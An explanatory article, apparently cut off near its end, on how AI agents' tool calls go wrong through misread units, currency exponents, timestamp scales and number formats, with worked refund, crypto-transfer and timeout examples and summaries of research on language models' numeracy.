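# Misread units, currency denominations and number formats in AI agents' tool calls

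## Units and number formats in tool calls

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model passes its choices to that software as text, and much of the text consists of numbers, such as the size of a refund, the length of a timeout, the date of a booking or the quantity of a crypto transfer. When a number is passed without its unit, the software may read it in a different one. If the model writes 42 for a $42 refund and the payment software reads amounts in cents, the customer gets 42 cents. The opposite mistake, writing 4200 when the software reads amounts in dollars, gives the customer $4,200.

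A scale error is an action that differs from the intended one by a conversion factor because a person or program read or wrote a number in the wrong unit or format. The factor is often a power of ten, such as 100 for cents and dollars, but it can be another number, such as about 2.2 for kilograms and pounds. Such errors are older than language models. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one team's software gave thruster impulse in pound-force seconds and another team's software expected newton-seconds, a factor of about 4.4. *Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units*, a blog essay on tianpan.co, treats that loss as a precedent for unit errors by agents. It argues that the difference now is that the caller is a model, which learned from other people's code, where `amount: 100` sometimes means one dollar and sometimes a hundred. The essay relies on examples and has no measurements,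 so it gives a plausible cause but doesn't show how often these errors happen.

### A refund of $42

A tool is a function that a developer makes available to a model. A tool call is the structured request in which the model names that function and fills in its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* lists refunds for lost orders among the things a tool might do. The refund tool below is invented, but its format follows *Tools* (2026), a specification page of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software.

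```json
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of a customer's payment",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "charge_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Identifier of the original charge"
      },
      "amount": {
        "type": "number",
        "description": "Amount to refund"
      }
    },
    "required": ["charge_id", "amount"]
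  }
}
```

The part under `inputSchema` is the schema, the machine-readable description of the tool's arguments: their names, their types, any limits on their values, and notes in prose. This one requires a string that identifies the charge and a number for the amount. Now suppose a customer paid $4,200 for a furniture order in a single charge and has returned one lamp from it, which cost $42. The model reads the customer's message and the tool definition, and it produces this call:

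```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "charge_id": "ch_1001",
      "amount": 4200
    }
  }
}
```

The first three lines mark the message as a request to run a tool. The argument that matters here is `"amount": 4200`. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a model only writes a request, while the developer's code performs the operation and the result goes back into the conversation. In the refund example, that code parses the JSON text into a string and a number, checks both against the schema, and sends an instruction to a payment service.

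Whether an amount of 4200 in a refund tool call means $42 or $4,200 depends on the developer's code. Many payment services take amounts in cents; Stripe's *Create a refund*, for instance, takes a positive integer in the smallest currency unit. If the code forwards 4200 unchanged, the customer gets $42. If the developer wrote the tool to take dollars, the code multiplies by 100 and sends 420000, and the customer gets $4,200. The model can't see this code because, according to Anthropic, Claude receives only the schema and the returned result. Like the argument, the result may well omit the unit, as in `{"status": "succeeded", "amount": 4200}`.

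Neither case produces an error message, because the original charge was large enough to cover both refunds. Stripe returns an error when a refund exceeds the amount left on the charge, so a customer who had bought only the lamp could not have received $4,200. The Model Context Protocol specification defines two kinds of error, one for requests with a faulty structure and one for failures during execution, such as a date in the wrong format or a value out of range. An incorrect refund that does not exceed the original charge triggers neither unless the developer has written a check for it.

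### Why the schema accepts 42 and 4200 alike

Developers write most tool schemas in JSON Schema, where `{"type": "number"}` requires only that a value be a number, so 42 and 4200 are both valid. JSON Schema also has keywords that restrict a number's range (`minimum`, `maximum` and their exclusive variants) or divisibility (`multipleOf`), but none of these specifies a unit.

Range limits catch only some unit errors. If a shop allows refunds up to $500 and sets a maximum of 500 on a dollar field, the validator rejects 4200 but accepts 400 from a model that meant $4.00 in cents. If the field holds cents, the maximum has to be 50000, so the validator accepts both 42 and 4200.

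Changing the type to `integer` does only slightly better. JSON has a single number type, and JSON Schema's *Numeric types* treats both 1 and 1.0 as integers. A cents field of type `integer` therefore catches an amount mistakenly given in dollars only if it isn't a whole number. It rejects 42.5, which a model might write for $42.50, but accepts 42 or 42.00.

OpenAI also offers a strict mode, which makes the model's calls conform to the schema reliably rather than on a best-effort basis. This prevents missing fields and misspelled argument names, but it doesn't affect whether the model sends 42 or 4200, since both conform.

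A developer can put the unit in a tool's prose description, in a field name, or in a separate argument. The Model Context Protocol page has an example tool whose output field `temperature` has type `number` and the description "Temperature in celsius", while another example on the same page returns the text "72°F". The specification's own field `ttlMs`, a lifetime in milliseconds, has the unit in its name. OpenAI's weather example has a separate `units` field that allows only the values `celsius` and `fahrenheit`. A validator can enforce the choice between those two words, but it cannot tell whether an accompanying number fits the chosen unit. A unit in a description has no effect on validation, so it helps only if the model reads it and acts on it.

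### Currencies

Most currencies have a major unit, such as the US dollar, and a minor unit, the smallest subdivision, such as the cent. *Currency codes*, documentation from the payment company Datatrans, calls the number of decimal places between the two the currency's exponent. An amount in minor units equals the amount in major units times ten to the power of the exponent.

The exponents come from ISO 4217, the international standard that also defines currency codes such as USD and JPY. SIX's *Your Source for Financial Data Standards* describes the Swiss financial company as the standard's official maintenance agency. SIX's lists give the exponent in a column headed "Minor Unit". It is 2 for most currencies and 0 or 3 for a sizeable minority.

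| Currency | Exponent | Minor unit | 42 major units, in minor units | 4200 minor units, in major units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar (USD) | 2 | cent | 4200 | $42.00 |
| Japanese yen (JPY) | 0 | the yen itself | 42 | ¥4,200 |
| Kuwaiti dinar (KWD) | 3 | fils | 42000 | KD 4.200 |

"Amounts are in minor units" does not always mean "multiply by 100". A model that has learned to multiply by 100 from dollar examples will charge a customer paying in yen a hundred times too much and a customer paying in Kuwaiti dinars a tenth of the price. Payment services also depart from the standard for a few currencies, as Adyen's *Currency codes* does for four.

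### Crypto tokens

Blockchains apply the same idea with larger exponents. They store a balance as a whole number of the token's smallest units, called the raw amount. USDC, a crypto token whose issuer keeps its value at one US dollar, has 6 decimals on the Ethereum and Solana blockchains, so 42 USDC is a raw amount of 42,000,000. SOL, Solana's own token, has 9 decimals, so 42 SOL is 42,000,000,000. Wallet apps usually show the everyday figure, but the instruction that moves the token uses the raw amount.

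A program that reads a raw USDC amount as whole tokens is off by a factor of a million. A program that converts the amount but uses another token's decimals, 9 instead of 6, is off by a factor of a thousand, and the result looks much less absurd.

Raw amounts can also be too large for programs to store exactly. Many programs hold JSON numbers in a format that represents whole numbers exactly only up to 2⁵³ − 1, about nine quadrillion, and Model Context Protocol imposes this limit on integer arguments that it copies into web request headers. For a token with 9 decimals, the limit is roughly nine million whole tokens, which few transfers reach. Ether, the currency of Ethereum, has 18 decimals, so a single ether is about 111 times the limit. Developers therefore often pass raw amounts as text strings, which preserves every digit but removes even the check that the value is a number.

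### Durations and timestamps

For durations, the usual confusion is between seconds and milliseconds. A timeout of 30 may mean 30 seconds or 30 milliseconds, and the number alone doesn't show which. In an example from tianpan.co, a model that has to schedule something "in five minutes" might write 300, 300000 or the ISO 8601 string `PT5M`. Only the ISO 8601 string includes its unit. A tool that expects seconds and receives 300000 will wait for almost three and a half days.

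Points in time have their own convention. An epoch timestamp counts the time since 1 January 1970 UTC, in seconds on many systems and in milliseconds on others, JavaScript among them. The sample refund on Stripe's page has a `created` value of 1692942318. In seconds, that is the morning of 25 August 2023. A program that reads the same digits as milliseconds arrives at 20 January 1970. In the other direction, a program that expects seconds and receives 1692942318000 lands around the year 55,600. (tianpan.co names a date 40 years ahead as the mark of this mix-up, but the arithmetic gives tens of thousands of years.)

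Timestamps are easier to check than amounts or durations because a present-day timestamp has ten digits in seconds and thirteen in milliseconds. But they often appear in the same record as amounts. The Docs.rs documentation for *async-stripe-shared 1.0.0-rc.6*, a library for programmers who use Stripe, shows a refund with an `amount` in cents and a `created` time in seconds, and gives both units only in comments beside the fields.

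### Ways of writing the same number

People and programs write the same number in different ways. Scientific notation gives a number as a figure times a power of ten, so `4.2e3` means 4.2 × 10³, or 4200. JSON permits this form, and a correct parser treats `4.2e3` and `4200` as the same value. Errors can arise when software handles the number as text. For example, JavaScript writes 0.0000005 as `5e-7`. Its `parseInt` function stops at the first non-digit character, so it turns that text into 5, which is ten million times too large.

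English uses a point before the decimals and commas between the thousands, and German does the reverse, so 1.234 on a German invoice means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four. JSON uses a point for decimals and allows no thousands separators, so a number in the `amount` field has only one reading. A model can introduce an error earlier, when it converts "1.234 EUR" in a German email to a JSON number. The correct value is `1234`, but copying the characters gives `1.234`, which is too small by a factor of a thousand.

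The separators in most written amounts can be read only one way. "1.234,56" can only be German style, and "42,00" has too few digits after the comma for a thousands group. An amount is ambiguous when it has a single separator followed by exactly three digits, and some payment formats produce such amounts. IXOPAY's *Currencies*, the documentation of a payment platform, allows developers to submit one hundred yen as "100.000 JPY", which a German reader would take for a hundred thousand. Kuwaiti dinars have three decimals, so they take this form whenever someone writes out the fils. For example, KD 4.200 is four dinars and 200 fils.

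Indian English groups the last three digits of a number together and the rest in pairs, so 1,00,000 is one hundred thousand (a lakh) and 1,00,00,000 is ten million (a crore). A program that deletes the commas gets the right value, but a reader who judges size by the number of commas will mistake 1,00,000 for the Western 1,000,000, which also has two, and be off by a factor of ten.

### Scale errors and errors of judgment

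An agent can also send too much money without confusing units. Suppose the same customer, who bought $4,200 worth of furniture, returned one $42 lamp. An agent that misunderstands the returns policy may conclude that the company owes the full price of the order and refund $4,200. This is an error of judgment, because the agent did what it set out to do. If the agent had correctly concluded that the company owed $42, but entered 4200 in a field that takes dollars, it would have made a scale error. Both errors refund the same amount, but a clearer argument name might prevent the scale error and not the error of judgment.

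To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out what amount the agent was trying to refund and at which step the figure changed. This takes the source record from which the agent got its figure, the text the model wrote before the call, the schema as the model saw it, the argument exactly as sent, and the payment service's own record of the amount that moved. Here are four possible logs for that order, in each of which the company owed $42, the argument was 4200 and the customer received $4,200:

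| Source record | Model's text before the call | Unit in the schema | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, $42.00 | "Refund $42 for the lamp" | dollars | Scale error: the model wrote cents into a dollar field |
| Lamp, `price: 4200`, in cents | "The lamp cost $4,200" | dollars | Scale error: the model read cents as dollars |
| Lamp, $42.00 | "Refund $42 for the lamp" | cents | Scale error in the tool's code, which converted a correct amount again |
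| Order, $4,200.00; lamp, $42.00 | "Refund the full order of $4,200" | dollars | Error of judgment |

In the second row, the agent concluded that the company owed $4,200 because it misread a unit, although the mistake sounds like an error of judgment. Without the source record, this row is hard to distinguish from the fourth.

The text a model writes before a tool call is better evidence of the intended amount than what it writes afterwards, since a later message to the customer may simply repeat the figure in the tool's result. Even the earlier text may not reflect the process that produced the digits. Still, if the model wrote that it would refund $42 and the payment record shows $4,200, the mismatch is strong evidence of a scale error.

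Where a log holds no such text, the ratio between the numbers is the next best clue. According to a tianpan.co essay, unit errors are off by suspicious factors of 100 or 1,000, so over many calls the amounts should fall into two clusters, one at the right size and one off by a factor of 100. The essay calls this pattern invisible in any single record. That is true of the clusters, but a single record can sometimes reveal the error, as the first row of the table shows. A round ratio is not proof. In the furniture example, $4,200 and $42 are both real prices from the same order, and the factor of 100 between them is a coincidence. Mix-ups of pounds and kilograms don't produce a round factor. And if the developer logged only the outcome of each call, such as "refund succeeded", there are no numbers to compare.

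## When a unit mistake makes an action larger

An agent refunding a $42 lamp might send $4,200 or 42 cents if it confuses dollars with cents. The first mistake costs the shop $4,158, which it may not get back. The second leaves the customer $41.58 short, and the customer will probably complain. The refund is too large if the agent allows for more decimal places than the field requires, and too small if it allows for fewer.

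### The size of the error

Let A be the intended amount in major units and e the exponent of the field, so that the software divides whatever number it receives by 10^e. An agent that scales the amount with exponent u writes A × 10^u. The software then executes:

```
A × 10^u ÷ 10^e = A × 10^(u − e)
```

The amount is off by a factor of ten for each decimal place by which u and e differ. A field that takes plain dollars has e = 0, even though the dollar's currency exponent is 2.

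| What the agent does | u | e | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes plain dollars in a cents field | 0 | 2 | 1/100 | $42 becomes $0.42 |
| Writes cents in a dollar field | 2 | 0 | 100 | $42 becomes $4,200 |
| Multiplies yen by 100 | 2 | 0 | 100 | ¥4,200 becomes ¥420,000 |
| Multiplies dinars by 100 in a fils field | 2 | 3 | 1/10 | KD 42 becomes KD 4.200 |
| Scales a 6-decimal crypto token as if it had 9 | 9 | 6 | 1,000 | 42 USDC becomes 42,000 USDC |
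| Writes a raw USDC amount in a whole-token field | 6 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 42 USDC becomes 42 million USDC |

An agent has to choose the unit separately for each currency. In Square's *Working with Monetary Amounts*, an amount of 100 means $1.00 or ¥100, depending on the currency code.

The exponent e can differ between API fields even when the currency is the same. The Icelandic króna no longer has a minor unit in practice, but Stripe still uses two decimals for it so that older software keeps working (*Supported currencies*). A charge of 5 krónur is therefore entered as 500. Datatrans uses an exponent of 0 for the króna, so an agent that follows Stripe's convention there charges 500 krónur instead of 5.

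### Why plain copying usually makes a payment smaller

People name prices in major units. If a customer asks for $42 back, the simplest thing an agent can do is copy 42 into the field, which means u = 0. Payment fields don't normally count in thousands of dollars, so e is normally zero or more. That makes u − e zero or negative, so the refund is either correct or too small.

Some of these undersized payments fail. Stripe's minimum charge is $0.50 for businesses that settle in US dollars, so it would refuse a $42 charge sent as 42, but a $60 charge sent as 60 would go through as 60 cents. Stripe's upper limit, $999,999.99 for most currencies, gives much less protection, because a charge inflated 100 times exceeds it only if the intended amount was $10,000 or more.

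A payment grows only if u is larger than e, so someone must have scaled the number up. One way is a conversion that the field doesn't need. PayPal's *Card currency brand table demo* gives amounts as decimals in major units, such as KWD 101.123, and an agent that converts to cents for such a field, as it would for Stripe, pays 100 times too much. The tool's own code can make the same mistake by converting an amount that the model has already converted. The other way is to treat a raw amount from a blockchain or database as whole units.

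The tianpan.co essay opens with the $4,200 refund, but it also argues that models default to dollars because ordinary prose does. An agent with that default would send 42 to a cents field and refund 42 cents instead of $42. The larger refund requires a habit of writing amounts in cents, and the essay doesn't show which habit is stronger.

Copying a number without converting it makes an action larger when the person's unit is smaller than the field's. A shopkeeper might ask for a 15% discount, which some fields take as 15 and others as 0.15. An agent that enters 15 in a field that expects a fraction requests a 1,500% discount. Similarly, an agent that enters 10 pounds as 10 in a kilogram field lists the parcel at 2.2 times its actual weight.

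### Timeouts

The formula also works for durations, with seconds as the major unit and milliseconds as a minor unit with exponent 3. An agent that copies "10 seconds" as 10 into a millisecond field allows ten milliseconds. In *Local shell commands on Windows can time out immediately*, ni chun reported a thousandfold error of this kind in Alma, an application in which a model runs commands on the user's computer. Even `echo hello`, which only prints a word, timed out. The application apparently passed a timeout in seconds to a JavaScript function that counts milliseconds, and multiplying by 1,000 in a local copy fixed the problem. This diagnosis is ni chun's own, and the developers were still reviewing the report. If it is correct, the model sent the right number and the tool's code omitted the conversion.

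Coding agents use different units for timeouts. In a copy of the code for OpenAI's Codex, one tool's `timeout` argument had no description, and a comment in the code wrongly gave its unit as seconds. *Small updates to ensure shell consistency* records that the developers corrected the comment to milliseconds and renamed the argument `timeout_ms`. *Add configurable timeout parameter to runTerminalCommand tool*, a change to the coding agent Continue, adds a `timeout` in seconds. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses both units. The variables that limit a command's running time are in milliseconds, according to its *Tools reference*, but the timeout for hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, is in seconds. Someone who writes 60000 to give a hook one minute actually gives it 16 hours and 40 minutes.

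A timeout that is too short is usually obvious at once, as it was in Alma, but one that is too long has no effect until a command hangs. A cap can limit the damage. Continue cuts any value above 600 seconds to 600, so a model that writes 30000, meaning 30 seconds in milliseconds, gets a ten-minute timeout, which is 20 times too long instead of 1,000 times.

### Timestamps

With an epoch timestamp, a unit error moves the date by decades or millennia, and the consequence depends on what the software does with a date that far off. Valkey, an open-source database, lets a program set a time at which it deletes an entry. Valkey's *EXPIREAT* describes a command that takes this time in seconds, and Valkey's *PEXPIREAT* describes one that takes milliseconds. Suppose an agent wants an entry to last until the start of 2027:

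| Number sent | Command | Date the database reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1798761600 | `EXPIREAT` (seconds) | 1 January 2027 | Correct |
| 1798761600 | `PEXPIREAT` (milliseconds) | 21 January 1970 | Immediate deletion |
| 1798761600000 | `EXPIREAT` (seconds) | around the year 58,970 | The entry never expires in practice |

Valkey deletes an entry immediately if its expiry time is in the past, so here the irreversible harm comes from a number that is too small. Amazon's DynamoDB, another database, requires expiry times in seconds and ignores any that are more than five years in the past, according to AWS's *Computing time to live (TTL) in DynamoDB*. The post that announced the feature, *New – Manage DynamoDB Items Using Time to Live (TTL)*, explains that this limit avoids accidental deletion after a malformed value. A date in 1970 therefore deletes nothing in DynamoDB, while the year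 58,970 has the same effect as in Valkey.

### Thresholds

When a number sets the cutoff for an action, a smaller number can mean a larger action. A user asks an agent to delete files older than 30 days, and the cleanup tool takes the age in seconds. The correct value is 2,592,000. If the agent enters 30, the tool deletes every file older than 30 seconds, which on most disks is nearly all of them. An unneeded conversion is dangerous in a payment but harmless here. If the tool takes days and the agent enters 2,592,000, the cutoff is about 7,100 years and the tool deletes nothing.

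The formula still gives the error in the threshold, but the number of extra deletions depends on the files. If 10 of the 1,000 files in a folder are more than 30 days old, the copied 30 could delete all 1,000. In an archive where every file is years old, it would delete the same files as the correct value.

With some thresholds, a number that is too large allows more than intended. If a manager wants to approve all refunds above $500 and the agent writes 500 into a cents field, the manager has to approve everything above $5, which is only a nuisance. If the agent writes 50000 into a dollar field, refunds of up to $50,000 go through without review. An instruction to delete records created before a certain date also deletes more as the number grows. If the agent writes milliseconds into a seconds field, the cutoff falls in the distant future and every record qualifies for deletion.

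### Misreading a tool's result

In a write-side error, the agent starts with the right amount but writes it in the wrong unit. In a read-side error, it misreads the unit of a number in a tool's result before deciding what to do. Sneha_Avuthu gave two examples of read-side errors from an evaluation in *MCP tool behavior issue*, a post on Shopify's developer forum. The catalogue tool returned a price of 600 with the currency code USD for a $6.00 T-shirt, and the model told the user that it cost $600. The tool returned 2500 for a $25.00 baby bath seat, which became $2,500. A reply in the thread confirmed that the tool returns prices in minor units, which are cents for US dollars.

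If the source holds the amount with exponent s and the agent reads it with exponent r, the agent believes the amount is A × 10^(s − r). Writing it into a second tool adds the write-side factor:

```
A × 10^(s − r + u − e)
```

An agent that copies the digits from one tool to another uses the same exponent for reading and writing, so r and u cancel and the factor is 10^(s − e). If both tools use cents, the factor is 1. The lamp's price, for example, is stored as 4200 cents. An agent that believes the price is $4,200 and copies 4200 into a cents refund field refunds the correct $42, though it may tell the customer to expect $4,200. If the same agent reads that the refund tool takes cents and multiplies by 100, it sends 420000 and refunds $4,200. A clear description on one tool can therefore expose an error that unclear descriptions on both had hidden. Copying gives no protection if the tools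 use different units, because 4200 from a cents catalogue becomes $4,200 in a dollar field.

Copying the raw amount also can't fix a decision based on the wrong size. An agent with a $50 budget that misreads the T-shirt's price as $600 won't buy it. Reading a balance as too small is more dangerous. A wallet with 42,000 USDC holds a raw amount of 42,000,000,000, and an agent that assumes 9 decimals instead of 6 sees 42 USDC. If it decides it can spare all 42 and copies the raw amount into a transfer, it sends 42,000 USDC. A large crypto transfer by an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde, covered in the section on reported incidents, may have involved a similar misreading.

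There is some evidence that models use a number in an unexpected unit without commenting on it. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly finished solutions to word problems, with a correct intermediate result restated in another unit, such as 10,800 seconds for 180 minutes. Accuracy fell by about 9% on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed the change and recomputed, while GPT-4o mini used the new figure and answered 9,600 seconds. According to the paper, models often checked their work after arithmetic errors but frequently passed over unit errors without comment.

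These were word problems, not tool calls, and newer models may do better. Some of the lost accuracy may come from correct answers given in a unit the marking scheme didn't accept, such as 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes. But a numeric argument in a tool call usually can't include the unit, so 9600 in a field that takes minutes would be 60 times too large.

### What one error in a thousand costs

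If an agent makes a share p of its payments k times too large and the rest correctly, it pays out V × (1 + p(k − 1)), where V is the intended total. With p = 1/1,000 and k = 100, it overpays by 0.001 × 99, or 9.9% of V. For a shop that means to make 10,000 payments of $100 each, $1 million in total, ten payments go out as $10,000 and the shop overpays by $99,000.

If the same ten payments had been made at a hundredth of the correct amount, the shop would have underpaid by only $990, or 0.099%. An agent would have to make 100 of these underpayments to match a single hundredfold overpayment. An error rate for unit mistakes is therefore hard to convert into a dollar amount without knowing the direction of each mistake.

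The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The formula gives the size of an error once u and e are known, but not how often an agent chooses the wrong u. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are as common in large payments as in small ones. If the agent only makes mistakes on yen orders, the result depends on the share of the shop's volume that is in yen.

It also assumes that every inflated payment goes through and nobody recovers the money. The first assumption is mostly false for Stripe refunds, because a refund can't exceed what is left on the original charge. A refund inflated 100 times therefore succeeds only if the intended refund was at most 1% of that amount. The $42 lamp in a $4,200 order is exactly at this limit, and a $43 lamp in the same order would have produced an error. A shop that mostly refunds whole orders would lose far less than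 9.9%. A crypto transfer is limited only by the wallet's balance and any plausibility check the developer has added, and the sender usually can't reverse it.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent. An agent that misreads a field once will probably misread it again the next time it sees the same schema. An average error rate of 1 in 1,000 could then mean that, among 1,000 shops of equal size, one overpays on every order and the rest never do. The expected loss across all the shops is still 9.9%, but that one shop pays 100 times what it intended until someone notices.

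## Experiments on reading written numbers

The formula in the previous section gives the size of an error when an agent chooses the wrong exponent but writes the digits it intended. Language models sometimes get the digits wrong too, and researchers have tested how well they read, compare, add and copy written numbers. Nearly all of these tests put bare numbers in a prompt, so they measure a skill that an agent needs for tool calls, but not how often tool calls go wrong.

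### How a model splits a number

A language model reads and writes text as text tokens, which are chunks of one or more characters from a fixed list. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these chunks. Many tokenizers get their list from byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text. This suits words better than numbers. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that GPT-3's tokenizer had a text token for some three-digit strings but not others, so it cut numbers of the same length in different places.

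Later tokenizers treat numbers more regularly. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, reads every digit as its own text token. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a text token for every string of one, two or three digits, and their tokenizer cuts a long number into groups of three, starting from the left. People who write thousands separators group from the right. Here are both splits of 8302080:

```
From the left:    830 | 208 | 0
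From the right:   8 | 302 | 080
```

In the split from the right, the last group always counts ones and the group before it counts thousands. In the split from the left, a group's value depends on how many digits follow it. The first group, 830, stands for 8.3 million here, but it would stand for 830 thousand in 830208 and 83 million in 83020801.

The number of digits is what makes zeros risky. A transfer of 42 USDC has a raw amount of 42000000, which a tokenizer like GPT-4's splits into 420, 000 and 00. The model has to produce the right number of groups and end with a group of the right width:

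| Groups written | Raw amount | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 420, 000, 00 | 42,000,000 | 42 USDC |
| 420, 000, 0 | 4,200,000 | 4.2 USDC |
| 420, 000, 000 | 420,000,000 | 420 USDC |
| 420, 000, 000, 00 | 42,000,000,000 | 42,000 USDC |
| 420, 001, 00 | 42,000,100 | 42.0001 USDC |

A missing or extra zero changes the amount by a factor of ten, and an extra group of three zeros changes it by a factor of a thousand. The number in the last row is also wrong, but it has the right length, and the transfer is off by a hundredth of a cent. When a model gets a number wrong in an experiment, it therefore matters for this topic whether the answer has the wrong length or only a wrong digit.

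### Adding with and without commas

Singh and Strouse tested whether the direction in which a tokenizer splits numbers affects arithmetic. They showed the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to eight solved examples, then asked them to add pairs of numbers with seven to nine digits. Users of these models can't choose how the tokenizer splits a number, so the researchers added commas. The tokenizer has no text token that mixes digits with commas, so 8,302,080 splits into groups counted from the right.

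With eight examples, GPT-3.5 answered 75.6% of the problems correctly without commas in the numbers and 97.8% with them. GPT-4 improved from 84.4% to 98.9%. To test whether commas helped only because they are common in ordinary text, Singh and Strouse also tried spaces, dollar signs and hash marks as separators, and accuracy stayed about as high. Padding the problem with extra spaces, which gives a model more tokens to work with but leaves the digit groups unchanged, did not help.

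The wrong answers followed an odd pattern. Without commas, GPT-3.5 did almost as well as with them when the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers added. When the sum was longer than both, as in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, accuracy fell to 8.25%. In that case, the digit groups in the answer (118, 315, 36) don't line up with those in the numbers added. The model nearly always wrote the first three digits correctly and the fourth incorrectly.

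These errors have little effect on scale, because a number with the correct length and first three digits is within 1% of the true value. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 400 addition problems of this harder kind. With the left-hand split, it got more than nine in ten wrong, but only two answers (0.5%) were invalid or had the wrong number of digits.

In the same experiments, however, accuracy often fell further when Singh and Strouse put separators after every third digit from the left, as in 830,208,0. In a few examples that they inspected, the model had "corrected" the input by adding trailing zeros. Completing 830,208,0 to 830,208,000 multiplies it by 100. Singh and Strouse did not count these cases, and nobody uses this format, but this is the clearest example in their work of digit grouping causing a scale error.

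GPT-3.5 also did nearly as well when the examples showed it how to repeat the problem with commas before answering as when the problem already had them. Since JSON numbers can't contain commas, an agent could do this only in its text before the tool call. The effect of the split was weaker in GPT-4's June 2023 version than in the March one, then grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume to be a smaller model. They suggest that larger models learn to overcome the split. All of these models are now several generations old.

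### Number Cookbook

In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a test that goes beyond addition, based on the Chinese school curriculum. It uses numbers written as integers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Its 17 tasks cover arithmetic, comparison, conversion between forms, and questions about digits, such as finding the fourth digit or counting the digits. Not every task applies to every form, so there are 41 combinations, with 1,000 questions for each combination and number length. The models had to answer immediately, without using tools or writing out their steps.

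GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, added short numbers almost perfectly and long ones badly:

| Digits in the longer number | Adding integers | Adding decimals |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | nearly 100% | 90% |
| 5–8 | 80% | 60% |
| 9–14 | about 40% | 15% |
| 15–20 | 15% | under 5% |

A dollar refund in cents usually has three to five digits, a raw USDC amount usually has seven or more, and one ether in raw units has 19. Payments in ordinary currency are therefore among the shorter, easier numbers in the table, and crypto transfers are among the longer, harder ones. Fractions and scientific notation were harder still, with average accuracy below 20% even for numbers of one to four digits.

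Yang and colleagues also scored whether answers had the right number of digits, using a measure called dlength that adds up the missing or surplus digits in each part of a number. In integer addition, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 kept dlength low at every length, but got more of the individual digits wrong as the numbers grew longer. This agrees with the GPT-3.5 result, where the sums were about the right size but contained wrong digits. In other tasks, the models also got the length wrong. When they had to pick the larger of two very long decimals, dlength rose to between 30 and 60 digits. However, the measure doesn't separate digits lost before the decimal point, which change the number's size, from digits lost after it, which barely matter.

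Some models could not reliably tell how many digits a number had. Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba, counted digits correctly almost every time for numbers in the shortest length range, half the time in the next range and less than 5% of the time in longer ones. An agent that tried to check a raw amount by counting its digits might therefore have done no better than one that didn't check.

*Number Cookbook* also isolates the effect of the tokenizer, which is impossible with a finished commercial model. The team trained small models from scratch on arithmetic with numbers of up to eight digits. The models differed only in whether their tokens held one, two or three digits, with the longer groups aligned from the right. The one-digit models were the most accurate, particularly on numbers longer than any in their training. They also gave fewer answers of the wrong length, so the choice of tokenizer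 can affect the size of an answer. These models had at most 3 billion parameters and were each trained on a single task, so the result is limited evidence about general models trained on trillions of words.

Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on examples of a task, helped a good deal. After a short run on a mixture of all the tasks, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters matched or beat GPT-4o at adding decimals and finding the larger of two numbers, but it improved little on questions about single digits. Changing the tokenizer of an already trained model made it worse, so developers can't simply switch an existing model to single-digit tokens.

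Writing out the steps also helped. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model to follow a written procedure line by line, and it then added six-digit decimals without error, while GPT-4o got 66% right. But each answer took about 17 times as long, and many longer problems no longer fit within the 2,000-token limit.

### Newer models, and 9.11 against 9.9

Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, reran the benchmark on more recent models. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for numbers of a familiar length and for longer ones:

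| Model | Familiar lengths | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4% | 85.0% |

With high thinking, Google's Gemini 3 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This almost removed the penalty for length, but used 21 times as many text tokens per question and made the model slightly worse on the easier problems. An agent that reasons at length before each payment might handle long raw amounts more safely, though Ni didn't test payments. The figures deserve some caution because Ni credits *Number Cookbook* to the wrong researchers and counts 44 combinations of task and form where the original has 41, and I know of no independent rerun that confirms the results.

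The same survey discusses the well-known mistake of claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, which Yang and colleagues also mention. In Ni's explanation, the tokenizer splits 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, and 9.9 into 9, a point and 9, and the model then compares 11 with 9. This is plausible, but Ni does not test it. Software version numbers are another possible cause, because version 9.11 does come after 9.9, and a model that had read many of them could make the same mistake with any tokenizer. Whatever the cause, this is an error of comparison rather than scale. An agent that believes a $9.11 fee exceeds a $9.90 limit will wrongly refuse to pay it, but it still reads the amount as $9.11.

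### Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580

Scientific notation is more relevant to the problem because its exponent directly sets the size of the number. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The answer is 580, since 5.7 × 10² is 570. The researchers generated pairs of numbers with two to nine digits, rewrote one number in each pair in scientific notation, and kept 1,600 pairs for the test. Each prompt included one solved example.

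GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that answers without reasoning first, was right on 94.19% of questions, or about 93 mistakes in 1,600 questions. Its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, reached 92.12%. Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 50% and 70%, and guessing would score 50%. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no mistakes.

Two of the small models, Llama 2 and Mistral, hardly compared the numbers. They almost always named the second one, apparently because the correct answer came second in the solved example. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in that example, Llama 2 switched to always naming the first.

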